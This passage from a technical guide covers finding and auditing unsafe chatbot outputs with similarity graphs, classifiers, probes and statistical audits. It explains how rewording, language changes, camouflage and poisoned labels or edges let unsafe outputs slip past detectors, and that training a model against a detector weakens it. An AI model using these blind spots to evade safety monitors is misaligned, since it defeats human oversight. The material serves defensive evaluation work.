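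That asymmetry is a problem for a team that relies on its classifier to find what the graph misses. The size of the effect is uncertain, though. Results of exactly 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that few responses were in the unsafe group. The same small language model wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the original meaning, so some of the flips may have been correct.

Features taken from hidden states can fail too. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found a direction in the hidden states of five models that identified dishonesty almost perfectly on the original questions. On reworded versions of held-out questions, its ranking score was only 52% to 59%. A graph built on such a feature could do very well in the team's own tests and still fail on outputs phrased differently.

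### Changes of language

Many embeddings group texts partly by language. *Steering beyond Language* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) took embeddings directly from a general language model and compared sentences in 18 languages. In 36.2% of comparisons, a sentence was closer to an unrelated one in its own language than to its translation. If a pool's unsafe seeds are all in English, most neighbours of an unsafe answer in another language may therefore be safe answers that share only its language.

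Dedicated multilingual embedding models don't entirely solve this. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) found that several retrieval models, including the widely used multilingual-E5, favour documents in the language of the query. *CREST* (2025) embedded translations of the same harmful prompts in 11 languages and found two clusters of linguistically similar languages. The languages were chosen from two groups already known to differ, so this result exaggerates how cleanly languages separate in general.

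Classifiers also work unevenly across languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems on hate speech without slurs or profanity and on harmless messages that resemble hate speech. The table gives ranking scores for an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier and balanced accuracy for individual native speakers judging the same cases.

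| Language | Classifier | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 84% | 99% |
| German | 78% | 91% |
| Arabic | 59% | 86% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 54% | 92% |

The five systems did reliably worse than the native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, which covered 11 languages. The classifier in the table was built to judge requests to chatbots, so this test was outside its intended use. Two of the three authors work for a company that sells a competing kind of safety system.

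Newer chatbots behave more consistently across languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) tested 13 models from 2025 and 2026 in 10 languages. For the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe answers in poorly resourced languages was within one percentage point of the rate in well-resourced ones. A pool from one of these models may therefore contain no more unsafe outputs in Bengali than in English, but the team's graph and classifier may still be worse at finding the Bengali ones.

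### Guarantees against poisoned labels and edges

Most defences against contamination have been tested but come with no guarantee. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves how many labels or edges can be changed without altering a prediction.

The method assigns each label to one of k groups by a fixed rule, trains a separate graph classifier on each group and takes a majority vote. Changing a label can affect only one group, so it can change only one vote. If 60 of 80 classifiers vote "unsafe" and the rest vote "safe", an attacker who changes 19 labels can at most narrow the vote to 41–39, and the verdict stays "unsafe". Using more groups can strengthen the guarantee but leaves fewer labels for training each classifier.

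On one small network of research papers, 80 groups had about 10 labels each, and the vote was close to 40% accurate, compared with 79% for a single classifier trained on all the labels. Gosch and colleagues generally brought accuracy back to between 70% and 80% by running label propagation inside each group, adding the highest-scoring results as extra labels and then training on them.

A safety team would need the guarantee to cover planted and rewritten outputs, but it assumes that nobody adds nodes and that each node's features stay fixed. Someone could change an edge in a citation network without changing a paper's text, but the edges in a similarity graph come from the text, so an attacker will usually have to change or add an output to change an edge.

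The method also assumes that neighbours share labels, and camouflage breaks that assumption. When Gosch and colleagues allowed changes to both labels and edges on small graphs, hardly any predictions were still guaranteed to withstand even one change. With 700 labels in 80 groups, the team in the running example would have about nine per group, perhaps two of them unsafe. The approach is more promising for a large set of cheap labels from users or a model judge, where someone might corrupt a few.

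### Countermeasures

Normalising text is the defence that takes the least extra work, since the team already does it to remove duplicates. The team should also use the normalised text for embedding, but show reviewers the original, because the alteration may be informative. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes an embedding-based filter that caught 7% of one set of altered harmful prompts without normalisation and all of them with it. At its default threshold, the same filter missed every prompt in another altered set. A lower threshold caught that whole set with no false alarms among 2,000 harmless prompts, but this threshold was found by testing on the same set. Normalisation works against alterations the team already knows about, but a new one may need another rule.

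Changing the embeddings addresses more of the problem. Pinneri and Louizos train a classifier to give every paraphrase of a response the same score, by minimising

(1/n) Σ |p_i − p̂|

where p_i is the score of paraphrase i and p̂ is a common target for the set. Using the average score as the target pushed scores towards "safe", so verdicts flipped less often but became less accurate. Pinneri and Louizos therefore set a lower target when a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest. This reduced flips in all six classifiers, from 28% to 9% in one case, and needed no new human labels. A team could then build its graph from the hidden states of such a classifier.

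The improvement only partly carried over to unfamiliar writing styles. In two of the classifiers, confidently unsafe responses flipped less often after training, but confidently safe ones flipped more often (from 6% to 10% in one and from 19% to 27% in the other).

Cao's reweighting and the retraining in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* target negation. Other methods try to reduce the effect of the language a text is written in. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) removes information about language from finished embeddings. Lin and colleagues remove it inside the model, which raised the score for matching English sentences to their translations in over 200 languages from 25 to 49 out of 100 but still left many translations unmatched.

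All these methods need testing on texts from more than one source. Frias used one set of texts to fit a similarity check that adjusts for shared wording, then tested it on two other sets. The check's balanced accuracy was 0.75 on one but only 0.53 on the other, which came from a separate writing session. It also makes sense to keep one embedding model and one classifier out of the chatbot's training, because a detector's results become less reliable evidence about a model once training rewards the model for passing that detector.

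Using several graphs makes evasion harder if the graphs miss different outputs. If two graphs each miss 30% of varied outputs, and their misses are independent, both miss only 9%. Two graphs that both depend on wording will miss many of the same outputs, so it may be better to build one from the original responses and the other from summaries translated into one language.

Another option is to compare outputs sentence by sentence. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, sentence-level scores correlated at 0.606 with human judgements of similar meaning, compared with 0.417 for embeddings of whole responses. To save computation, the labelling team could compare sentences only for pairs of outputs that the first graph links, but this can't restore links that the first graph missed.

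Reviewers should then read outputs on which the graphs disagree. The team will need to sample these outputs, because disagreement on just 3% of the pool would mean 3,000 outputs, or 100 hours of reading. This method will still miss unsafe outputs that every graph places among safe ones.

Grouping outputs by account doesn't use their text. Suppose the 1,000 scattered outputs come from 50 accounts, each with 20 unsafe outputs among 100. After finding one unsafe output from an account, reviewers can read its other outputs, about a fifth of which are unsafe, and find another roughly every ten minutes. These links are useful for choosing what to read but not for copying labels, since about 80% of the copied labels would be wrong. People can weaken the links by opening new accounts or sharing old ones, and outputs from the team's own tests may have no accounts at all.

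Grouping by effect means linking outputs that accomplish the same thing in different words. Sabadin and colleagues argue that harmful acts, such as asking someone to keep a secret or demanding payment, vary less across languages than the words that express them. They haven't tested whether a system built on this idea works better, because suitable test sets don't yet exist. For a chatbot, the team would need a model to describe each output's effect, and that model might describe varied outputs wrongly too. Grouping by effect looks more promising for agents, because their logs show which files they changed or which messages they sent, however they described their work.

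The last defence is to read a fixed share of outputs at random, which works equally well whatever form the unsafe ones take. If the team gives 2 of the 20 places in each batch to random outputs, it will read 54 of them over 27 batches. If 1% of outputs are unsafe, it has only a 42% chance of finding any this way. If those places would otherwise go to outputs with a 50% chance of being unsafe, the team also misses about 27 unsafe outputs that it would have found.

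Random reading uses a lot of the labelling budget for a search method, but any unsafe output it finds can show the team what its other methods miss. These outputs can also become seeds, unlike those in the audit sample. The team should compare each one with its propagated score and its classifier verdict. If several score low on both, it should suspect camouflage and move more of its budget to random reading and to signals that don't depend on the text.

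## Checking the labels and estimating what was missed

After the search, the team still has to find out how reliable its reviewers' labels are and how many unsafe outputs it didn't flag. It can't answer either question from the labels it already has, because most labelled outputs have only one label and the query strategy usually picked them for looking suspicious.

### How often reviewers disagree

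Disagreement about safety is common, even over the same text. In DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations, a diverse group of 123 raters judged the safety of every conversation. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, fitted a model to these ratings in which each conversation has its own mix of three possible labels. Under that model, two raters give a conversation the same label with probability

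Σ α_m (α_m + 1) / (A(A + 1))

Here α_m is the model's fitted parameter for label m, and A is the sum of these parameters. The fitted values are 5.22, 0.86 and 2.75, so two raters would disagree 49% of the time. The same calculation gives 36% for toxicity in social-media comments and 39% for offensiveness in a set rated by people from 21 countries. These figures are rough, because the paper checked the model only against the overall share of each label.

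Trained reviewers with a written rule should do better, just as Krause and Chang's experts did better than crowd workers. But Berlin and Swanda's readers still often disagreed about non-violent crime.

A team can measure its own disagreement by having two reviewers label the same 50 outputs. About half should be likely violations, because when few outputs are unsafe, reviewers can agree on nearly all of them by chance, as neighbours in the graph can. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

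κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If the reviewers agree on 20 unsafe and 22 safe outputs, and each marks 4 others as unsafe, agreement is 84% and kappa is 0.68.

### A second rating or a new output

Each second rating means the team labels one fewer unread output. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the team will use the labels.

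*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes simulations, based on the work in *Forest vs Tree*, of using human ratings to distinguish a better model from a worse one. If the test compares each model with the majority verdict, rating more items helps more than adding raters per item. If the test uses the full range of opinion instead, it often needs more than 10 raters per item. About 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the team balances the number of items and raters per item well.

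Those simulations treated every rating as independent, but a strict rater is strict on every item. In a follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) kept track of who rated what. On the toxicity comments, the number of ratings needed to compare models on accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500, though one rating per comment was still best. On the DICES conversations, the same comparison needed 5,000 ratings, with 40 per conversation.

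Other studies also support reading more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which used three sets of emotion labels, found that a second extra rating improved predictions only about a third as much as the first. In its simulations, spreading a fixed budget over more items did better in all 15 settings, and the difference was significant in 14.

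A similar trade-off applies to audits. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, simulated audits of texts that people had already labelled. Asking one rater per text made the confidence intervals 1.53 times as wide as using each text's settled verdict, and taking the majority of three raters made them 1.16 times as wide. Interval width shrinks with the square root of the number of texts, so matching the width from settled verdicts would take about 2.3 ratings per settled verdict with single raters and about 4 with majorities of three. Single raters therefore need fewer ratings, but they estimate how often an average reviewer would call an output unsafe, while majorities estimate how often most reviewers would.

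Seeds need more care, because propagation copies their mistakes. Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, introduced a way to compare a second label on a read item with a first label on a new one. Their method scores how certain each item's best current label is and sends the items with the lowest scores to reviewers. For an item with at least one label, the score is

s = (w_M p_M + w̄/K + Σ w_j p_j) / (w_M + w̄ + Σ w_j)

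p_M is the probability that a classifier gives to the item's best current label, and p_j is the probability implied by reviewer j's label. The weights w_M and w_j reflect how reliable the classifier and the reviewer are, w̄ is the average reviewer's weight, and K is the number of classes. For an unread item, the formula omits both sums over reviewers.

Suppose all the weights are equal, there are two classes, and a typical reviewer matches the consensus 90% of the time. A reviewer has labelled an output safe, but the classifier gives it an 80% chance of being unsafe. The output's score is the average of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, or 0.53. An unread output that the classifier assigns to one class with 80% probability scores the average of 0.8 and 0.5, or 0.65. The output with the lower score is labelled next, so the first output gets a second label before the unread one is read. If the classifier had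 instead given the first output an 80% chance of being safe, it would score 0.73 and the unread one would come first.

The method needs adjusting when unsafe outputs are rare, because it weights the classifier by comparing its error rate with the error rate from always choosing the most common label. If 95% of the outputs with two or more labels are safe, always choosing "safe" is wrong on only 5% of them, so a classifier that is wrong on 6% gets a negative weight. The team should therefore include many suspected violations among the outputs it labels twice.

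Goh and Mueller tested *ActiveLab* on images and tabular data. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) later tested it on news articles labelled by crowd workers. Methods that collected repeat labels, including *ActiveLab*, tended to beat those that relied on the single best annotator.

With a similarity graph, a second reading is most useful for seeds with many strong links. In the Wi-Fi example, one unsafe label raised the scores of forty outputs, so spending two more minutes rereading that seed would protect all forty scores from a labelling mistake.

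### When disagreement is information

Annotators can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) distinguish annotation error from plausible differences in judgement. They point out that active learning usually assumes each item has one true label and that the annotator supplies it without error. Methods that ask for repeat labels drop the second assumption but still treat disagreement as error.

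When two reviewers disagree, the team can ask each which part of the written rule they relied on, to find out whether one made an error or they judged the case differently. Suppose a chatbot gives a drug dose and suggests seeing a doctor, and one reviewer labels the answer unsafe while the other labels it safe. If the second reviewer misread the dose, the team should correct the label. If the rule doesn't cover whether suggesting a doctor makes it acceptable to give the dose, the team needs a new ruling, because a third vote would settle the label without fixing the rule.

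Sometimes both reviewers apply the rule correctly and still disagree about how serious a risk is. The team can then use the share of "unsafe" votes as the label, because the harmonic solution works with a seed fixed at 0.4 just as it does with one fixed at 0 or 1. Before counting the results, the team should set a policy on whether to remove an output that two of five reviewers call unsafe. That output would count as safe under a majority rule but unsafe under a rule that requires only two votes.

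### Reviewers who lean on the machine's answer

Showing reviewers a model's verdict saves time, but it can stop them from checking. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) analyses reviewers whose pay depends on accuracy and who can submit an AI assistant's answer unchanged. As the assistant improves, reviewers gain less from checking its answers.

In Yin and colleagues' simplest case, a reviewer who makes effort e catches an assistant's mistake with probability e, at a cost of e²/2. If the assistant is wrong with probability p and each correct answer pays R, the reviewer's most profitable effort is pR. Keeping effort at 0.5 therefore takes a payment of 5 when the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, but 50 when it is wrong 1% of the time. They prove that any payment based only on accuracy must grow without limit to keep effort from falling as the assistant's error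 rate approaches zero.

Their remedy is to give the reviewer some tasks, called sentinels, on which the assistant's suggestion is deliberately wrong, and to pay a bonus for correcting it. If a share ρ of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is b, the reviewer's most profitable level of effort is ρb, whatever the assistant's error rate. With 10% sentinels and a bonus of 5, that level is 0.5. The experiments used simulated reviewers, so they don't show how real reviewers would respond.

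The problem would be severe in an audit of unflagged outputs, nearly all of which are safe. An auditor who saw low scores and marked everything safe would almost always be right, but would find none of the unsafe outputs that were missed. The team should hide scores and model verdicts from auditors. It can also mix in 20 known unsafe outputs to see how many the auditors catch, and leave those 20 out of the estimate.

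### Why chosen labels give the wrong rate

Suppose 350 of the 700 outputs chosen for labelling are unsafe. That is a rate of 50%, compared with 1% in the pool. Reviewers have read 35% of the pool's 1,000 unsafe outputs but only about 0.35% of its 99,000 safe ones, so an unsafe output was about 100 times as likely as a safe one to reach a reviewer. The team can't calculate that factor from the 700 labels alone, because it depends on the total number of unsafe outputs, which the team is trying to estimate.

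The choice of outputs to review also distorts the estimate of precision. If reviewers read the highest-scoring outputs in a flagged group and find 90% of them unsafe, a smaller share of the unread ones is probably unsafe. Averaging the propagated scores over the pool doesn't solve the problem either, because those scores come from labels on the same chosen outputs.

### Weighting each label

If the team knows the chance it gave each output of being selected, it can correct for unequal chances. The inverse-probability estimate of the unsafe share is

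p̂ = (1/N) Σ y_i / π_i

where N is the size of the pool, π_i is the probability of selecting output i, and y_i is its label. The sum covers only the outputs that reviewers read. An output with a 1 in 10 chance of selection stands for ten outputs, itself and nine others like it.

Suppose the team selects 200 of 2,000 suspicious outputs at random, and 100 of the other 98,000. Reviewers find 80 unsafe outputs in the first group and one in the second, so the raw unsafe rate among reviewed outputs is 81 out of 300, or 27%. To estimate the rate for the whole pool, each reviewed output counts as 10 in the first group and 980 in the second. This gives 800 + 980 = 1,780 unsafe outputs, or 1.8% of the pool. Without the one unsafe output from the second group, the estimate would have been 0.8%, so a single rare find can more than double the result even though the method is right on average.

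The correction works only if every output had a known, nonzero chance of selection. If the team always reads the highest-scoring outputs, most outputs have no chance of selection, and later weighting can't correct for that. The team can avoid this by drawing outputs at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores and a small minimum probability for the rest. It can change the probabilities from batch to batch, as long as it sets and records them before each draw.

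### Starting from the scores

The team can also start from the scores it already has and use human labels to correct them. With an audit sample of n outputs drawn at random from the whole pool, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ f_i + (1/n) Σ (y_j − f_j)

The first term is the average score f over the whole pool, and the second is the average of label minus score in the audit sample. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference, after a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. Suppose scores average 1.5% over the pool and 1.6% in an audit sample of 300, and reviewers label 1% of that sample unsafe. The second term is then 1% − 1.6%, or −0.6%, and the estimate is 1.5% − 0.6%, or 0.9%.

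Better scores make the estimate more precise. Suppose the team flags 2,000 outputs, 40% of them unsafe, and the other 98,000 include 200 unsafe ones. With labels alone, a random audit of 300 outputs estimates the total number of unsafe outputs with a standard error of 574. If every flagged output has a score of 0.4 and every other output has 0.002, the correction reduces the standard error to 476. Reaching that precision with labels alone would take an audit of about 440 outputs. Poor scores can make the estimate less precise than labels alone, so the PPI++ variant reduces the weight on the scores when they don't help.

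When outputs have different chances of selection, the two methods combine:

p̂ = (1/N) [Σ f_i + Σ (y_i − f_i) / π_i]

Yue and Vance prove that an estimate of this form is right on average however bad the scores are, even if someone designed them to mislead the audit. The proof requires that every output has a known, nonzero chance of being selected, and that the score used for an output doesn't depend on its own audit label. The team should therefore fix its scores and cut-off before the audit, and keep the audit labels out of propagation. The estimate's accuracy also depends on the reviewers, because weighting can't correct a mistake they make consistently.

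### The audit in the running example

Suppose the team flags 2,000 outputs after propagation, leaving 98,000 unflagged. To keep the arithmetic simple, we ignore the 700 outputs that reviewers have already read. The team uses its 300 audit labels on 150 randomly chosen flagged outputs and 150 randomly chosen unflagged ones.

Of the 150 flagged outputs checked, 60 are unsafe. Precision is about 40%, so the flagged group contains about 800 unsafe outputs. The 95% interval runs from 32% to 48%, or about 640 to 970 unsafe outputs.

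None of the 150 unflagged outputs is unsafe. It would be easy to conclude that recall is close to 100%, but a clean sample only limits how common missed outputs can be. If a share p of the unflagged outputs is unsafe, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)^150. That falls to 5% when p is about 2%, so the 95% upper bound is 2% of 98,000, or 1,960 missed outputs. If we hold the 800 fixed, recall could be as low as

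800 / (800 + 1,960) = 29%

In the running example, the team has missed 200 of the pool's 1,000 unsafe outputs, so its recall is 80%. Even so, the 150 unflagged outputs it labels would all be safe about 74% of the time. A clean audit of this size is weak evidence that the team missed few unsafe outputs, because it would probably get the same result whether it had missed 20 or 200.

To show with 95% confidence that it has missed no more than 200 unsafe outputs, the team would need to label about 1,470 unflagged outputs and find all of them safe. That would take 49 hours of reading and exceed its whole budget of 1,000 labels. If the team had missed 200, an audit of this size would find no unsafe outputs only 5% of the time. It would have an even chance of finding none if the team had missed about 46.

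Reviewers' mistakes can change these figures a lot. If auditors notice only 80% of unsafe outputs, the bound rises from 1,960 to 2,450. False alarms matter even more when nearly everything is safe. In the Civil Comments data that Yue and Vance used, a single rater flagged between 6% and 10% of the comments that most raters called non-toxic, depending on how often the comment used words like "you". At 6%, auditors would wrongly mark about 9 of the 150 unflagged outputs as unsafe, which would suggest nearly 6,000 missed outputs. Rereading those nine takes 18 minutes, so the team should recheck every unsafe verdict in this part of the audit.

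The team might want to check the result after every label and stop once the interval is narrow enough. An ordinary 95% interval becomes less reliable when used this way, because each check is another chance for it to miss the true value. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes intervals that stay valid whenever the team stops. In a test on news headlines, the method needed 616 human labels to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide for the share of misinformation, while the best alternative needed 742. But 55% of those headlines were misinformation, so the test is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a pool with 1% unsafe outputs.

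### Where to put the audit labels

Dividing the pool into groups and drawing a separate random sample from each is called stratified sampling. It lets the team use more labels where they reduce uncertainty most. For estimating the total number of unsafe outputs, Neyman's rule gives group h a number of labels proportional to

N_h √(p_h (1 − p_h))

where N_h is the size of the group and p_h is its unsafe share. A group gets more labels if it is large or its outputs are hard to predict. Yue and Vance use a similar rule for single items, which also allows for differences in how much each label costs.

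The table compares four ways to use 300 labels when 800 of the 2,000 flagged outputs and 200 of the unflagged outputs are unsafe. For the last one, we also assume that 150 of the 200 missed unsafe outputs are among 5,000 outputs that score just below the cut-off.

| Plan | Flagged | Just below the cut-off | Other unflagged | Standard error of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random over the whole pool, labels alone | about 6 | about 15 | about 279 | 574 |
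| Equal split between flagged and unflagged | 150 | about 8 | about 142 | 370 |
| Neyman's rule, two groups | 54 | about 13 | about 233 | 312 |
| Neyman's rule, three groups | 74 | 64 | 162 | 230 |

The three-group plan is the most precise, but it depends on each group's share of unsafe outputs, which the team doesn't know beforehand and would have to guess from its scores or a small pilot sample. A group with a guessed share of zero would get no labels, but the group that looks safest may well contain unsafe outputs that evade detection. Each group therefore needs a minimum number of labels.

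Stratifying also doesn't remove the problem with clean samples. If the 162 labels on the other 93,000 outputs are all safe, up to about 1,700 of them could still be unsafe. Bounds are more useful for smaller groups. If 150 labels on the 5,000 outputs just below the cut-off were all safe, at most about 100 of those outputs would be unsafe.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a platform safety system that applies the same idea. The system uses a model's predictions to help choose which content to sample, and it estimates prevalence daily with confidence intervals. A language model labels the sample, so the estimates also depend on its accuracy.

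### Simulated audits of toxicity labels

In October 2026, Yue and Vance ran the most detailed test of these methods. They used seven collections of text that people had already labelled for toxicity, hate speech, abuse, personal attacks or safety, so they could compare each audit's result with the correct one. Most of the texts are comments and posts, but one collection contains 78,874 turns of conversation between people and chatbots. For each combination of collection and labelling model they tested, they ran 500 simulated audits per method and budget.

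The Threadsafe method has language models or classifiers score every text and uses 10% of the budget to label a pilot sample. It then trains a model to predict the human labels. In four further rounds, it favours texts whose labels are hard to predict and matter most to the answer, but chooses at least a tenth of each round uniformly at random. Finally, it corrects the predictions with the weighted formula above. A labelling team could use propagated scores in the same way.

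The audits mainly estimated patterns, such as whether toxicity rises as a thread gets deeper. The table shows how often each method's 95% intervals contained the correct answer. The lowest figures are for the worst combination of data, labelling model, budget and quantity being estimated.

| Method | Average, 250 labels | Lowest, 250 labels | Average, 1,000–8,000 labels | Lowest, 1,000–8,000 labels |
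|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threadsafe | 94.9% | 92% | 94.9% | 92% |
| Sampling by the labelling model's uncertainty | 94.4% | 85% | 94.9% | 82% |
| Stratified sampling with Neyman's rule | 93.1% | 69% | 94.8% | 89% |
| Threadsafe's predictions with uniform sampling | 93.1% | 79% | 94.4% | 87% |
| Human labels alone, uniform sampling | 90.3% | 59% | 94.2% | 80% |
| PPI++ | 89.1% | 55% | 93.8% | 68% |

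The methods that sampled uniformly did badly when a few texts had a large effect on the answer, because a small random sample usually missed them. At 1,000 to 8,000 labels, Threadsafe's intervals for these patterns were typically 37% narrower than those of PPI++ and 24% narrower than those from stratified sampling.

A common shortcut did much worse. It uses a random sample of human labels to adjust the model's scores, then averages the adjusted scores without further correction. For the patterns, its intervals contained the correct answer in 21% of audits with 250 labels and 5% with 8,000, because extra labels narrowed the interval around a wrong value. The shortcut should work better for a pool's overall unsafe rate, which the random sample adjusts directly. But it could still mislead a safety team comparing languages or kinds of harm, because a model can overestimate the unsafe rate for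 one group and underestimate it for another even when its overall average is correct.

Threadsafe did not choose its labels to estimate prevalence or one other quantity, but its intervals for these two quantities contained the correct answer 95.0% of the time on average, and at least 92.2% of the time in every combination. This is encouraging for a team that wants one audit to answer several questions. However, the share of positive texts ranged from 7.5% to 43.3% across the collections, well above the 1% in the running example. Yue and Vance also chose the method's settings using the collections they tested it on, and their intervals rely on a normal approximation.

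That approximation can fail when unsafe outputs are rare. If 1% of a pool is unsafe and a team audits a simple random sample of 300 outputs, the standard 95% interval, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), contains the true rate only about 80% of the time. Most of the failures happen when the sample includes no unsafe outputs or just one, which makes the interval too low and too narrow. A team that finds so few should use exact binomial intervals within each group and report the upper bound on missed unsafe outputs alongside its estimate of recall.

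## When a trained classifier or a model judge is the better use of the budget

Propagation can score only outputs that resemble something a reviewer has read. If the pool has few near copies, if new outputs arrive every day, or if the graph fails the neighbour test, the team may get more from its 1,000 labels by training a text classifier, training a probe (a small classifier that works on a language model's hidden states, also called activations), or calibrating a model judge that labels every output. In each case 300 labels still go to the audit, which leaves 700.

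### What each use needs and costs

| Use of the labels | What it needs | Cost per new output | Outputs outside the pool | How errors arise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity graph | An embedding that reflects safety, and a seed near every unsafe group | One embedding and a neighbour search | Take the average score of their neighbours, or no score if they have none | Neighbours have different labels, or a group has no seed |
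| Text classifier | Varied examples of both labels | One pass through a small model | Get a score at once, but a poor one if they differ from the training examples | The classifier relies on words or styles that happened to go with a label |
| Probe | Examples of both labels, and access to a model's activations | Almost nothing if the chatbot has already computed the activations | Get a score at once, but a new chatbot needs a new probe | The probe relies on a feature that matched the labels only in training |
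| Model judge | A written rule and a capable model | One pass through a large model | Get a verdict under the same rule | The judge misapplies the rule, often in the same way to similar outputs |

The computation needed to process a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. A judge with 8 billion parameters needs about 44 times as much per token as a classifier with 180 million, and it also has to process the written rule. If the rule and an output together come to 1,500 tokens, and the judge costs $1 per million tokens, labelling a pool of 100,000 outputs still costs only $150. The difference matters more to a company with hundreds of millions of outputs a day.

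The same 700 labels can serve all four methods, since training a small classifier on them takes minutes, but the methods require reviewers to read different outputs. A graph needs a label in every group, a classifier needs varied examples of both kinds, and a judge needs testing on the outputs it is most likely to get wrong. A team that has already built a graph can try a simple classifier on the same embeddings. In the *SYNAPSE-G* test, a classifier of this kind that could score the whole collection found more of the rare comments than propagation did.

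### Classifiers that also learn from unread outputs

Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on labelled and unlabelled texts together. Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, tested it using DeBERTa, a language model with 180 million parameters, on WildGuardMix, a public collection of prompts and responses with harm labels. Of the 34,038 training pairs for responses, they kept the labels on 200 or 2,000, half of them harmful, and treated the rest as unlabelled.

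The simplest of their three methods, FixMatch, works on two altered versions of each unlabelled text. The classifier predicts a label for the lightly altered version. If its confidence passes a threshold, that prediction becomes a provisional label, and training pushes the classifier to give the same label to the heavily altered version. The total loss is

l = l_s + λ l_u

where l_s is the error on human labels, l_u is the error on provisional labels, and λ sets how much the provisional labels count. MarginMatch also drops texts whose provisional labels have been unstable during training. MultiMatch combines the predictions of three output layers.

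These methods assume that altering a text doesn't change its label, a risky assumption in safety work. Dinută and colleagues first altered texts by translating them into another language and back, but this often changed the text too little or, with Russian, changed it completely. They then used two small models without safety training to find the words that carried the harmful meaning, replace them with words with the same intent, and lightly reword the rest.

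The table gives F1 scores for harmful responses, averaged over three random choices of labels. XSTest and Aegis 2.0 are separate collections that the classifier never trained on.

| Training | Labels | WildGuard | XSTest | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 200 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.566 |
| MultiMatch, translation | 200 | 0.611 | 0.577 | 0.544 |
| MultiMatch, model rewording | 200 | 0.607 | 0.563 | 0.538 |
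| Human labels only | 2,000 | 0.689 | 0.641 | 0.632 |
| MultiMatch, translation | 2,000 | 0.709 | 0.557 | 0.621 |
| MultiMatch, model rewording | 2,000 | 0.704 | 0.672 | 0.683 |
| Human labels only | 34,000 | 0.721 | – | – |

On WildGuard, the unlabelled responses added about 0.02, while ten times as many human labels added 0.10. The gain from unlabelled responses also depended on where the test data came from. Across all three methods and both kinds of alteration, semi-supervised training beat human labels alone in 11 of 12 comparisons on WildGuard, but in only 10 of 24 on the other two collections. The paper claims that, with 2,000 labels, semi-supervised training improves results on every collection, but this relies on choosing the best method for each one, which a team couldn't identify in advance.

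Prompts were easier. With 200 labels, the best method raised F1 on WildGuard from 0.748 to 0.795. With 2,000 labels, it reached 0.856, close to the 0.870 from training on all 77,000. But on a set of prompts from OpenAI, every semi-supervised method with 2,000 labels did worse than training on those labels alone.

The balanced label sets are the biggest obstacle to applying these results. A set of 2,000 contains 1,000 harmful examples, and at 1% prevalence a team would have to read about 100,000 random outputs to find that many. If half of the 700 chosen labels in the running example turned out to be "unsafe", the team would have 350 harmful examples, which is between the numbers in the study's two settings. The unlabelled outputs would also be 99% safe, so nearly all the confident provisional labels would be "safe", and the classifier might learn little about unsafe outputs from them.

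### Probes and their scaling laws

A probe has far fewer weights to fit than a full classifier, so it might need fewer labels. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, October 2026) measured how many labels probes need. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models from five families, using between 32 and a million labels from six datasets they built for the study. They define a probe's error as one minus its ranking score, so random guessing gives an error of 0.5.

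Two formulas describe most of what they found. With plenty of labels, the error settles at a floor that depends on the size of the model:

E(N) = A N^(−α)

With fewer labels, the error lies between guessing and that floor:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

N is the model's size in billions of parameters and D is the number of labels. A, α and B are constants that must be fitted for each task and model family. A larger model lowers the floor and reduces the number of labels needed to approach it.

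In the dataset closest to applying a written rule, each example pairs a piece of content with a policy clause, and the task is to decide whether the content breaks the clause. For the Qwen2.5 models on this dataset, the formula's constants are A = 0.129, α = 0.162 and B = 2,388. With 700 labels, the formula predicts an error of 0.32 for the 7-billion-parameter model, or a ranking score of 68%. The predicted error falls to 0.14 with 7,000 labels, or to 0.19 with the 72-billion-parameter model and the same 700 labels. These figures are rough because the formula was typically off by 0.04 on this task.

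The number of labels needed varies enormously between tasks. The table gives the measured numbers for two Qwen2.5 models.

| Task | 7B, score of 80% | 7B, score of 90% | 72B, score of 80% | 72B, score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 96 | 920 | 32 or fewer | 120 |
| Harmful requests inside injected text | 250 | 8,200 | 34 | 1,300 |
| Agreement with false claims | 870 | 3,000 | 280 | 780 |
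| Policy violations | 2,600 | 220,000 | 1,100 | 88,000 |
| Harmful requests inside jailbreaks | 5,000 | Not reached | 540 | 20,000 |
| False statements | 6,200 | Not reached | 480 | 2,900 |

With 700 labels, a probe on the larger model would score at least 80% on every task except policy violations, which is the task most like the team's own.

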